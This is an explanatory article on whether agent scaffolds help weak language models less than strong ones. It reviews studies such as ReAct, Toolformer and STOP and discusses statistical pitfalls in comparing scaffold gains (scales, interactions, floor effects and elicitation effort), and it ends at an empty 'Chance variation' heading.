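# Whether agent scaffolding helps weak models less than strong ones

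## What is an agent scaffold, and what does the question ask?

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that lets it act. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can suggest a fix for a bug but cannot open the file, change the line or run the program to see whether the fix worked. The scaffold carries out the actions the model specifies and returns the results to it, repeating this until the model finishes or the budget runs out. The model and scaffold together make up an AI agent, and the same model can score very differently with different scaffolds.

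Researchers disagree about which models benefit most from scaffolding. Some think elaborate scaffolds help weak models but do little for strong ones, which can manage without them. Others think weak models can't make use of elaborate scaffolds, so the gains go to models that were already good. Controlled experiments from 2026 support both views, sometimes within a single paper.

Much of this literature says "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) records a finer usage, in which the scaffold is what a developer assembles before the model runs (instructions, tool descriptions) and the harness is the program that then runs it. In practice the two overlap, because the program keeps rebuilding those contents during the run. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats the two words as equivalent. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes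 a harness a harness*, points out that an "evaluation harness" is different, since it runs an agent against benchmark tasks and grades the outcome.

### One task, turn by turn

The *agent loop* page in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, works through a small example. A developer types a request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that the scaffold executes and answers, to run the command `npm test`. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then makes tool calls to read auth.ts and the test file. After receiving their contents, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth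 turn, the model reports the fix in a sentence and makes no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Each model output is either a final message or a tool call. After a tool call, the scaffold appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Even in a loop this simple, small settings can affect whether the model succeeds. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have ended the auth.ts run before the edit. The model would then have failed a task well within its ability.

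*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern of having a language model alternate written thoughts with actions. It expands the agent's set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought only adds to the text from which the model chooses its next action, and changes nothing in the outside world. The cycle of written reasoning, tool call and result is now called the ReAct loop.

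A scaffold that consists only of that loop can be very small. The core of the agent mini-SWE-agent takes about 100 lines of code, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Its only tool is a command-line shell, and each step just appends to the history. de Macedo would perhaps not count it as a harness, since under that paper's definition a harness must actively manage what the model sees, and a program that only accumulates history is a "naive wrapper". The looser usage, which includes such programs, is more helpful for comparing scaffolds because the bare case needs a name too.

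### What a scaffold can add

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what enters the prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking the results. Even a minimal scaffold handles each of these, if only by default. More elaborate scaffolds add parts, and the failing test in auth.ts can illustrate what those parts do.

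In a bare loop, the model edits a file by writing a shell command, and it must get the quoting right. With a typed tool, the model instead fills in the declared fields of a named operation. The shell tool in Codex, for instance, requires a command as a list and accepts an optional working directory and time limit. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added four typed tools to mini-SWE-agent, for reading, writing, editing and finding files. Typed tools spare the model some detailed work, but they also require a new format in which it can make mistakes.

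A scaffold may also keep a written plan. In Hu and colleagues' version, the model maintains a short to-do list with at most one item in progress. The scaffold copies the list back into the prompt and reminds the model to update it after several rounds without a change. This would be overkill for auth.ts but makes more sense for a job that takes a hundred steps.

Self-correction can mean rerunning the tests after an edit, which gives the model new evidence from outside, or asking the model to reread its own patch, which gives it no new evidence. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in its records of agent runs that repairs succeed when the scaffold returns a usable signal of failure, while a model's final check against criteria it set itself often misses real errors.

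Every result makes the prompt longer, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Scaffolds therefore also manage context, most often by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. If the developer had begun by forbidding changes to the test file, the summary might have left out that instruction.

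Subagents are another way to save room. The main model hands a subtask, such as finding every place in the project that uses auth.ts, to a separate run with a fresh history, and gets back a report rather than the whole search. A scaffold can also make several attempts and choose the answer by majority vote. Yao and colleagues did this with 21 chains of reasoning per question, which raised accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Voting works well for short answers, but two correct patches rarely match character for character, so a coding scaffold would do better to choose among attempts by running the tests.

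### How weak is weak?

"Weak" and "strong" are relative terms, and the studies apply them to very different gaps. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a scaffold for models of 2 and 4 billion parameters that run on a personal computer, with models of 12 and 35 billion as controls. In one comparison, Hu and colleagues label Claude 3.7 Sonnet weak and Claude 4 Sonnet strong, though in a bare loop the two solve 52.8% and 64.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Li and colleagues tested only large recent models, yet the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, never solved more than 6 of 63 hard command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, while the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, never solved fewer than 31.

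So two papers can both report that "weaker models gain more" without testing any of the same models, or even models of the same size. A comparison of last year's frontier model with this year's is poor evidence about a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

The ranking of models by strength also has to come from outside the experiment. Hu and colleagues order their Qwen and DeepSeek models by a separate coding index. If they had used the bare-loop scores, a model with an unlucky baseline run would have looked weak, and its return to a more typical score on the next run would have looked like a gain from the scaffold.

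### The question as an interaction

A scaffold gain is a model's score with the scaffold minus the same model's score with a stated baseline. The numbers below are invented.

| | Bare loop | Elaborate scaffold | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Strong model | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

The scaffold helps both models, and the strong model is better in both columns. Neither fact bears on the question. What matters is the difference between the two gains, 15 − 5 = 10 points, which statisticians call an interaction. Had both models gained 10 points, there would be no interaction, however useful the scaffold. (The size of an interaction, and sometimes even its direction, depends on whether one counts in percentage points or in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.)

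An interaction between scaffold and model may have nothing to do with the model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues recorded 57.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 49.2% for GPT-6 Astra in the scaffold OpenHands. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude fell to 30.2% and GPT rose to 60.3%. This interaction is large, but both are frontier models, so it doesn't show whether weak models gain less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) predicted that less capable models would show larger scaffold effects on general-assistant tasks. The effects differed between models by far more than chance would explain, but not in the predicted direction.

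Detecting an interaction also takes more data than detecting a gain, because an interaction is a difference between gains. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports how often four models complied with banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. The test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, which the paper rightly calls suggestive rather than conclusive.

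Some papers instead measure scaffold sensitivity, meaning how much one model's score varies across several scaffolds. In the banking study, qwen3.8-flash-next ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, while the differences for deepseek-v4.1-flash were no larger than chance would produce. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, Harness-Bench, as finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. But sensitivity doesn't show whether scaffolds raise or lower scores. The finding is equally consistent with scaffolds helping weak models more and with most scaffolds lowering weak models' scores while one leaves them unchanged.

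### Three possible answers

As ability increases, the gain may fall, rise, or climb to a peak and come down again.

It falls if the scaffold supplies something the model lacks. A scaffold that always runs the tests helps a weak model that forgets to run them, but not a strong model that would have run them anyway. The developers of mini-SWE-agent write on PyPI that they put great emphasis on special tools and interfaces in 2024, but found much of this unnecessary a year later, with more capable models. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about scaffolds in general, which tend to get simpler as models gain abilities that the software used to provide. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where AI models built scaffolds for other models, GPT-5.4-mini likewise gained more than the already stronger Gemini-3.5-flash.

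Stronger models gain more from a scaffold if it mostly offers opportunities that the model must recognize and use. For example, a subagent's usefulness depends on the brief that the main model writes for it, and the scaffold's extra instructions take up room in the prompt even when the brief is poor. The effect is stronger on long tasks, because small improvements at each step compound. On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program from scratch, Hu and colleagues found that only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode, a full coding product, than in mini-SWE-agent.

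Scaffolding helps mid-strength models most when the weakest models cannot use the scaffold and the strongest hardly need it. Hu and colleagues saw something like this when they tested the DeepSeek family on SWE-bench Pro, a set of issue repairs. The OpenCode scaffold helped DeepSeek-R1 little and the intermediate models more. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scaffolds being compared scored nearly the same, at 34.3% and 33.7%.

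If the gain from scaffolding peaks at middling ability, much of the disagreement between studies could be only apparent. A study of two models can show only whether the gain rises or falls between them. A study comparing a weak model with a middling one would find that the gain rises with ability, while a study comparing the middling one with a strong one would find that it falls, and both would be correct for the models they tested.

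### Gain over what?

The definition of a gain includes a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the question.

Comparing an agent with a baseline that has no tools tests whether acting helps. Yao and colleagues ran this comparison with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. On HotpotQA, their ReAct agent, which could search Wikipedia, scored 27.4%. This was 1.7 points better than the same agent without written thoughts, but 2 points worse than the model reasoning step by step with no tools. On Fever, a test of fact-checking, the agent beat the tool-free model by 4.6 points. For many agent tasks this baseline is useless, because a model without tools cannot read auth.ts and so scores zero whatever its ability. The agent's entire score then counts as gain, so stronger models automatically gain more.

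Coding research usually uses a bare loop as the baseline, to isolate what additional scaffolding contributes. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard similarly runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, so that scores reflect the models and not the software around them. But a bare loop is not fully neutral. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* notes that developers now train frontier models with particular scaffolds. A model may therefore do better in the scaffold it was trained with.

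Differences in budget also complicate this baseline. Generating twenty-one votes uses far more compute than generating one answer, so when a scaffold does better by using more compute, its design may not be the reason. Partly for this reason, *Mingbird* fixes the budgets across its comparisons, but many studies run each scaffold with its default budget.

The remaining option is to compare one full product with another, as Li and colleagues do. This helps a buyer choose a product for a given model, but it gives no fixed baseline for measuring a gain. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% on Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands, which is 27 points higher than in PI, 22 higher than in DeepSeek's scaffold, and 8 higher than in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models.

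## Why did early experiments suggest that scaffolds need a capable model?

Three papers from 2022 and 2023 each tested one method on models of different sizes or strengths, and found that the weaker models gained little from it or did worse. ReAct tested a loop of reasoning and acting, Toolformer tested single tool calls, and the Self-Taught Optimizer tested whether a model could write better scaffolds for itself. Together, they suggest that scaffolds help only models above a certain level of ability. But the models tested are now several generations old, and one result in the ReAct paper weakens this conclusion.

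### ReAct on smaller models

Yao and colleagues compared model sizes only on HotpotQA questions, using Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They prompted each model in four ways: to answer directly, to reason step by step and then answer, to search Wikipedia without writing any thoughts, and to run the full ReAct loop. Each prompt contained six questions with worked solutions in the relevant format, from which the model had to learn the procedure.

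With the 8B and 62B models, ReAct came last of the four methods. With the 540B model it came third, still slightly behind both methods that used no tools. The paper's more impressive gains come from other tasks, such as the text game ALFWorld, where PaLM-540B succeeded in 71% of games with written thoughts and 45% without them. The paper did not test the small models on those tasks.

The loop had a drawback even for the large model. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failures each from ReAct and from step-by-step reasoning, and found reasoning errors in 47% of the ReAct failures and 16% of the others. With ReAct, the model often got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They attributed these errors to the fixed format, which limits how the model can reason.

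Fine-tuning the two smaller models, which means training them further instead of relying on examples in the prompt, moved ReAct from the worst of the four methods to the best. The training data for ReAct were 3,000 trajectories, each a full record of thoughts, actions and results that ended in a correct answer. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompted method at 62B, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompted method at 540B.

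Fine-tuning changed neither the number of parameters nor the loop, so size alone can't have been the obstacle. An 8B model could run ReAct on these questions, but it couldn't learn the format from six examples. Yao and colleagues explain the original result the same way. Someone who tested only prompting would have wrongly concluded that small models can't use ReAct.

I wouldn't read too much into the reversal, though.

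Yao and colleagues explain in a post on the work that the successful trajectories came from PaLM-540B, so the small models still depended on a capable one during training. Training and testing also used the same kind of question, with only three possible actions (search, look up, finish). The two methods without tools that were compared with ReAct began to degrade early in fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning on them mostly teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them false.

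### Toolformer and the 775-million-parameter threshold

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained their models to call tools. A Toolformer model writes a call in the middle of its text, such as a request to divide 400 by 1,400. The software pauses the model, runs the calculator, inserts the result, 0.29, and lets the model continue.

To make the training data, a model inserted candidate calls into ordinary web text, and the software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if

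L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the following text when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. In other words, the result had to make the next words noticeably easier to predict. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the surviving calls in place.

They applied this method to four models from the GPT-2 family, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and to GPT-J, with 6.7 billion. The tools were a calculator, a question-answering system and Wikipedia search. Below about 775 million parameters, models scored much the same with the tools on or off. Above that size the tools helped, and the gap between scores with and without them was still large at 6.7 billion. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-J scored 14.8% after this training with tool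 calls disabled and 40.4% with them enabled. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, scored 14.0%.

This is the clearest early evidence that tool use requires a minimum ability, below which a tool adds nothing because the model can't call it properly or can't use its output. But that minimum depends on the tool. Wikipedia search was an exception to the 775-million-parameter threshold, and Schick and colleagues suggest that it was easier to use. Their models also made at most one call per question and couldn't feed one tool's output into another, so the threshold applies to tool use much simpler than a ReAct loop.

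The surrounding software also affected how much even GPT-J gained from tools. On the Web Questions dataset, the model called a tool for only 8.5% of questions under ordinary settings and scored 19.3%. Schick and colleagues then changed the software to start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the model's ten most likely next outputs. With this change, GPT-J called a tool for every question and scored 26.3%, so its low rate of tool calls had hidden much of the benefit.

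### Writing a scaffold instead of using one

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, so the model was rewriting the scaffold that called it. They repeated this for several rounds.

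They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle in which a program is given strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings.

The average score rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas, such as genetic algorithms or local search, but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. Some of its changes, such as replacing strings at random, did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. The damaged improver then carried out the next round of improvement. Mixtral's score fell more slowly, partly because it made small and mostly harmless changes,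 such as improving documentation.

Before any self-improvement, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 with the original improver, 65% to 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more complex solutions, which ran out of time more often. So the weaker model worked well inside a simple scaffold but failed to design a better one. Whether GPT-3.5 could benefit from a scaffold that GPT-4 had designed is a separate question. It is closer to how people use scaffolds, since the model in an agent rarely has to write the software around it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger scaffolds and larger budgets might make up for some limits of weaker models.

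### Do the three results support a general rule?

A lack of training in tool use, rather than limited capability, could well explain the prompted ReAct results, and the fine-tuning result supports this explanation. It doesn't explain the threshold in Toolformer, where all the models were trained on tool calls. It also hardly applies to the Self-Taught Optimizer, where the task was to write code.

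A related objection, clearest for the Self-Taught Optimizer, is that the researchers designed their prompts around the strongest model. Zelikman and colleagues tried several versions of the starting prompt and chose the one that drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4. A prompt that asks for creativity may be a poor choice for a model whose ideas are sound but whose code is buggy. The objection is weaker for ReAct, because Yao and colleagues say they wrote their examples without tuning the format. When they ran GPT-3 on ALFWorld with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM-540B, it beat PaLM, 78.4% to 70.9%. They suggest that GPT-3's training to follow instructions may explain this. PaLM was ahead on a shopping task, 40% to 35.8%, according to the table in their code repository.

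*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), a later critique, argues that ReAct succeeded on tasks such as ALFWorld because the prompt examples closely resembled the test problems, not because the model alternated thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could affect performance. If that is right, the large model did better partly because it was better at imitating examples in a prompt, a skill that small models can partly replace with training.

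Scaffolds may still require a minimum ability, but models do not reach it at one fixed size. The size needed depends on the model's training and on what the scaffold requires of it. A calculator requires one well-formed call, a ReAct loop requires a sensible choice after every result, and methods such as Reflexion and Self-Refine also require the model to criticize its own work.

### Small models now train on tool use

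Developers no longer expect a small model to learn tool calling from six examples. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents, in environments that another 8B model simulates. *SimpleTool* (2026) adapts models as small as 0.5 billion parameters to tool calling. It reports that its smallest model was more accurate than FunctionGemma, a small Google model, on a test of mobile-phone actions.

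Gemma 4 E4B, also from Google, is a small model that calls tools competently. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested it alongside 15 other open-weight models and GPT-5 on tasks of increasing difficulty. Every model had the same instructions and eight tools, and called the tools in its own built-in format. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

| Task | Qwen3 0.6B | Gemma 4 E4B (4B) | GPT-5 |
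|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 44% | 96% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Choosing a branch after a result | 4% | 32% | 51% |
| Combining sources and recovering from conflicts | 8% | 4% | 42% |
| Long plan under lasting constraints | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On single calls, the 4B model does about as well as GPT-5. Even the 0.6B model, which is smaller than Toolformer's threshold, gets nearly half of them right. The differences are larger when the model has to decide what to do with a result. Each row is based on only five tasks, repeated with different wordings, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but both small models' scores drop steeply after the second row.

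Parameter count also poorly predicts where a model falls on this ladder. Ministral-3 got 84% of single calls right with 8 billion parameters but only 24% with 14 billion. In *AuditKIT* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did about equally well on questions that required a call. The larger model more often recognized that no tool applied, but the difference was within the margin of error.

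A model above the minimum can also score zero. On one of the long planning tasks, the 8B Ministral model failed all five attempts because it wrote out its answer without calling the tool that submits it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction that it must call the tool, the model passed all five. The same instruction didn't help four other models, including GPT-5, because they failed before they had an answer to submit.

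## How can gains be compared between a weak model and a strong one?

Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model's score from 10% to 20% and a strong model's score from 70% to 82%. Which model gained more depends on the scale used to measure the gain.

| Scale | Weak model | Strong model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +12 | Strong |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.0 | 1.17 | Weak |
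| Share of failures removed | 11% | 40% | Strong |
| Log-odds | +0.81 | +0.67 | Weak |

The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They rise from −2.20 to −1.39 for the weak model and from 0.85 to 1.52 for the strong model.

### Which scale for which question?

Percentage points are the more useful measure for a company that plans to run 1,000 tasks once each. The scaffold gives it 100 more finished tasks with the weak model and 120 more with the strong one. If the company can retry each task until a test passes, the ratio of success rates is more useful. With independent attempts, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the scaffold cuts the attempts per success from 10 to 5 for the weak model, but only from 1.43 to 1.22 for the strong one. If the scaffold doesn't raise the cost of each attempt, it halves the weak model's cost per success.

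The share of failures removed matters when a person has to clean up after every failure. With the strong model, the scaffold cuts that work by 40%.

Researchers can use log-odds to test whether a scaffold works equally well on two models with different starting points. A percentage point is harder to gain near 0% or 100% than in the middle, and log-odds adjust for this. On a log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2.2% is the same size gain as going from 50% to 69%.

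Some scales for measuring gains favor either the weak model or the strong one almost automatically. A model that starts at 70% can't improve by a ratio of more than 1.43, while a model that starts at 10% has to reach 46% to remove 40% of its failures. A paper that reports only ratios will therefore tend to find that weak models gain more.

*Self-Harness* (2026), which describes a method for automatically improving scaffolds, reports its gains as ratios but also gives the scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the improved scaffold raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.0% to 36.7% and the stronger GLM-5 from 46.1% to 57.0%. Qwen gained more on all four scales: percentage points, ratio, log-odds, and share of failures removed. On the held-out tasks alone, the scales disagree. Qwen went from 23.8% to 38.1% and GLM from 42.9% to 57.1%, so both gained 14 points, but Qwen gained more in ratio and log-odds, while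 GLM removed a larger share of its failures (25% against 19%). The held-out set also looks very small, since every score on it is a multiple of 1/42, so chance could easily account for differences of this size.

### Which interactions survive any rescaling?

Psychologists had the same problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall drops more in one condition, but this doesn't show that people forget faster there, because recall only reflects the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. Under two of them, people do forget faster in the condition where recall dropped more. Under the third, they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forget more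 slowly where recall dropped more.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness when used to measure how well a model uses a scaffold. Loftus showed that, in a two-by-two comparison, only a crossover interaction remains under every rescaling that preserves the order of scores. With two models and two scaffolds, a crossover means either that the better scaffold for one model is the worse one for the other, or that the model that scores higher with one scaffold scores lower with the other. Neither happens in the worked example, so a change of scale can remove its interaction.

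*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) includes an incidental result in which R2E-Gym, a scaffold with more features than the minimal one it was compared with, helped a weak model and hurt a much stronger one. On SWE-bench Verified at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B averaged 16.4% in the minimal scaffold and 22.3% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral 2 fell from 63.8% to 35.4%. Because one score rose and the other fell, the weaker model benefited more on any scale. This doesn't show that the difference in ability was the cause, because R2E-Gym may suit Qwen models better than Devstral. Another team had used it to train a coding model based on Qwen3-32B.

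In the Self-Taught Optimizer, scores rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with GPT-3.5. That difference in direction holds on any scale, but the weaker claim that a scaffold helps both models and helps the weak one less depends on which scale is used.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a borderline case, in which a treatment affects one group but not the other. Toolformer's smallest models fit this description, since they scored about the same with and without tools. In principle no rescaling removes such an interaction, because a gain of exactly zero is zero on every scale. But a non-significant gain may not be exactly zero, and tests have little power to detect a small gain when scores are near the floor. Crossovers also seem to be rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two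 interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as crossovers.

Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to statements about the raw data. "The strong model gained two points more on this benchmark" is true and may be all that a buyer needs, but it doesn't show that strong models make better use of scaffolds in general. Switching to log-odds doesn't solve this, since Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that no scale is privileged. They suggest checking several plausible scales and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them, as the overall result in *Self-Harness* does.

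*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) provides a quick check for two-by-two comparisons. The smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. In the worked example, the models differ by 61 points on average, the scaffold adds 11 points on average, and the interaction, measured as half the difference between the gains, is 1 point, so the interaction can't be interpreted.

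Larger studies can sometimes rule out a simple additive pattern even without a crossover. The scores below are from an example in Loftus, with the conditions relabeled as models and scaffolds.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Scaffold B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Scaffold C | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Model 3 scores highest in every scaffold, and every model scores highest in scaffold C. Suppose the effects of model and scaffold add up on some hidden scale. Model 2 in scaffold C beats Model 3 in scaffold B, so going from B to C must add more than going from Model 2 to Model 3. Model 1 in B beats Model 2 in A, so going from A to B must add more than going from Model 1 to Model 2. Together, these mean Model 1 in C should beat Model 3 in A. But Model 1 in C scores 50% and Model 3 in A scores 55%, so no such scale exists.

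This check, called double cancellation, needs at least three models and three scaffolds. Real scores are noisy, so a researcher also needs a statistical test such as the one in *The monotonic linear model* (2026). A failed check shows only that the gains really differ between models, not that weak models gain less.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

The choice of tasks can make a scaffold appear to help either the weak model or the strong one more, even if it adds the same amount, say 0.8, to both models' log-odds of success on every task and so helps them equally on that scale.

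| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% → 2.2% | 50% → 69% |
| Strong model | 50% → 69% | 99% → 99.5% |

Testing only on the hard tasks would show the scaffold helping the strong model by 19 points and the weak one hardly at all. Testing only on the easy tasks would show the opposite. A floor effect limits the weak model's gain on the hard tasks to about one extra success in 100 tasks, and a ceiling effect limits the strong model's gain on the easy tasks.

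On *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, task completion rates can be too low to show differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 both complete 4.1% of tasks on a single attempt, but Claude meets 48.0% of the grading criteria and Grok 40.8%. A scaffold could help either model meet many more criteria without completing more tasks.

A possible ceiling appears in *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026), which tested three of Anthropic's models on converting legislative documents to XML, a structured file format. The full scaffold raised Haiku, the weakest, from 0.677 to 0.948 and Opus from 0.806 to 0.946. Opus could not have gained more than 0.194, so its smaller gain is partly built in. Still, Haiku closed 84% of its distance to a perfect score and Opus only 72%, so the weaker model did better even on the scale that usually favors strong ones. What the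 scores can't show is whether the models really ended up equal. Harder documents might separate them again. (On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were likewise much closer on the easier questions.)

The most direct remedy is to include tasks of graded difficulty, as *AgentFloor* did with its ladder from single tool calls to long plans. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a stricter version called matching, in which each group gets material chosen so that all groups start with the same score. For scaffolds, each model would get tasks that it solves half the time in the bare loop. If both models start at 50%, the one that finishes higher has gained more on all four scales and on any other scale that preserves order. But the two models would no longer face the same tasks, and a scaffold may suit one set better than the other.

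Partial credit can also reveal gains near the floor, but it changes what the score measures. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), 50.81% of runs on general tasks earned at least 0.8 of the available credit, but only 26.22% earned full credit. GPT Sol's average score varied little across seven scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points, while its rate of full credit varied by 9.12 points. A study that reported only partial credit would have missed most of that variation, which matters to users who need finished work.

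Item response models, which come from educational testing, use tasks of every difficulty at once. A common form is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. A scaffold gain is then an increase in θ, which researchers can estimate for a weak model mostly from easy tasks and for a strong model mostly from hard ones.

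One well-known metric is the time horizon, used by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a professional needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's is 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's method as an item response model in which the time a professional needs for a task stands in for its difficulty. A scaffold that raises a weak model's time horizon from 4 to 8 minutes and a strong model's from 4 to 8 hours doubles both.

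That comparison seems fairer than raw scores, but it assumes that a scaffold changes success rates by a similar amount on tasks of every length. This is doubtful for scaffold components such as context management, which should matter mostly on long tasks. The model with the longer horizon would then benefit more because its tasks are longer.

### Unequal effort

Elicitation means using prompting, tooling and tuning to bring out what a model can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple scaffold, which had two shells and a file editor, stopped after 50 messages and made no extra attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model.

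A study that put a weak model in the simple scaffold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the public one would thus have credited the model with nearly 30 points that came from elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues say that top scaffolds typically use more compute and often include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests, so the higher score isn't due to better design alone. They also acknowledge that their high-elicitation data points almost always come from different scaffolds.

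Teams put more scaffold-tuning work into some models than others. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reports spending around two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every other model ran in the same scaffolding with at most minor changes, and METR calls its results a reasonable lower bound. This is a sensible way to study the frontier, but it would be a problem in a study of scaffold gains, because a scaffold tuned on strong models might help weak ones less simply because it wasn't tuned on them.

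More engineering doesn't always raise the score, though. In February 2026, METR tested whether models did worse in its general-purpose scaffolds than in commercial coding products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before one is carried out. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

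To be fairer to the products, METR rescored correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also repeated the Claude Code test with four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. The products still had some disadvantages. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user, probably because people mostly use Codex interactively. METR's own two scaffolds may also have had an advantage, since preliminary measurements suggest that each model ran in the better of the two. The comparison included only two models, both strong, so it can't show whether a weak model would have gained from Claude Code or Codex.

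The adapter, which is the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, can affect scores even more than the choice of scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison from *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. That 54-point difference is about twice the 27.4-point spread among the five scaffolds that *Claw-SWE-bench* compared on one model. A reader who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the scaffold was useless.

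Such faults can affect some models more than others. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a software defect caused failures mainly when Claude models ran in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Excluding the affected runs widened the measured gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions from 14 to 28 points, but did not change the gaps for the Google and OpenAI models.

Testing two models at the same settings can still favor one of them. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model at its developers' suggested temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its output, and again at zero. In the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview dropped from 31.4% at its suggested temperature to 20.4% at zero, while Devstral 2 stayed at about 64%.

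A study can reasonably run every model in an unmodified scaffold, which shows what a user would get without further work. Alternatively, it can put the same tuning effort into every model, which comes closer to showing what each could gain. The two designs may well give different answers for weak models, so a paper should state which it used.

### Chance variation

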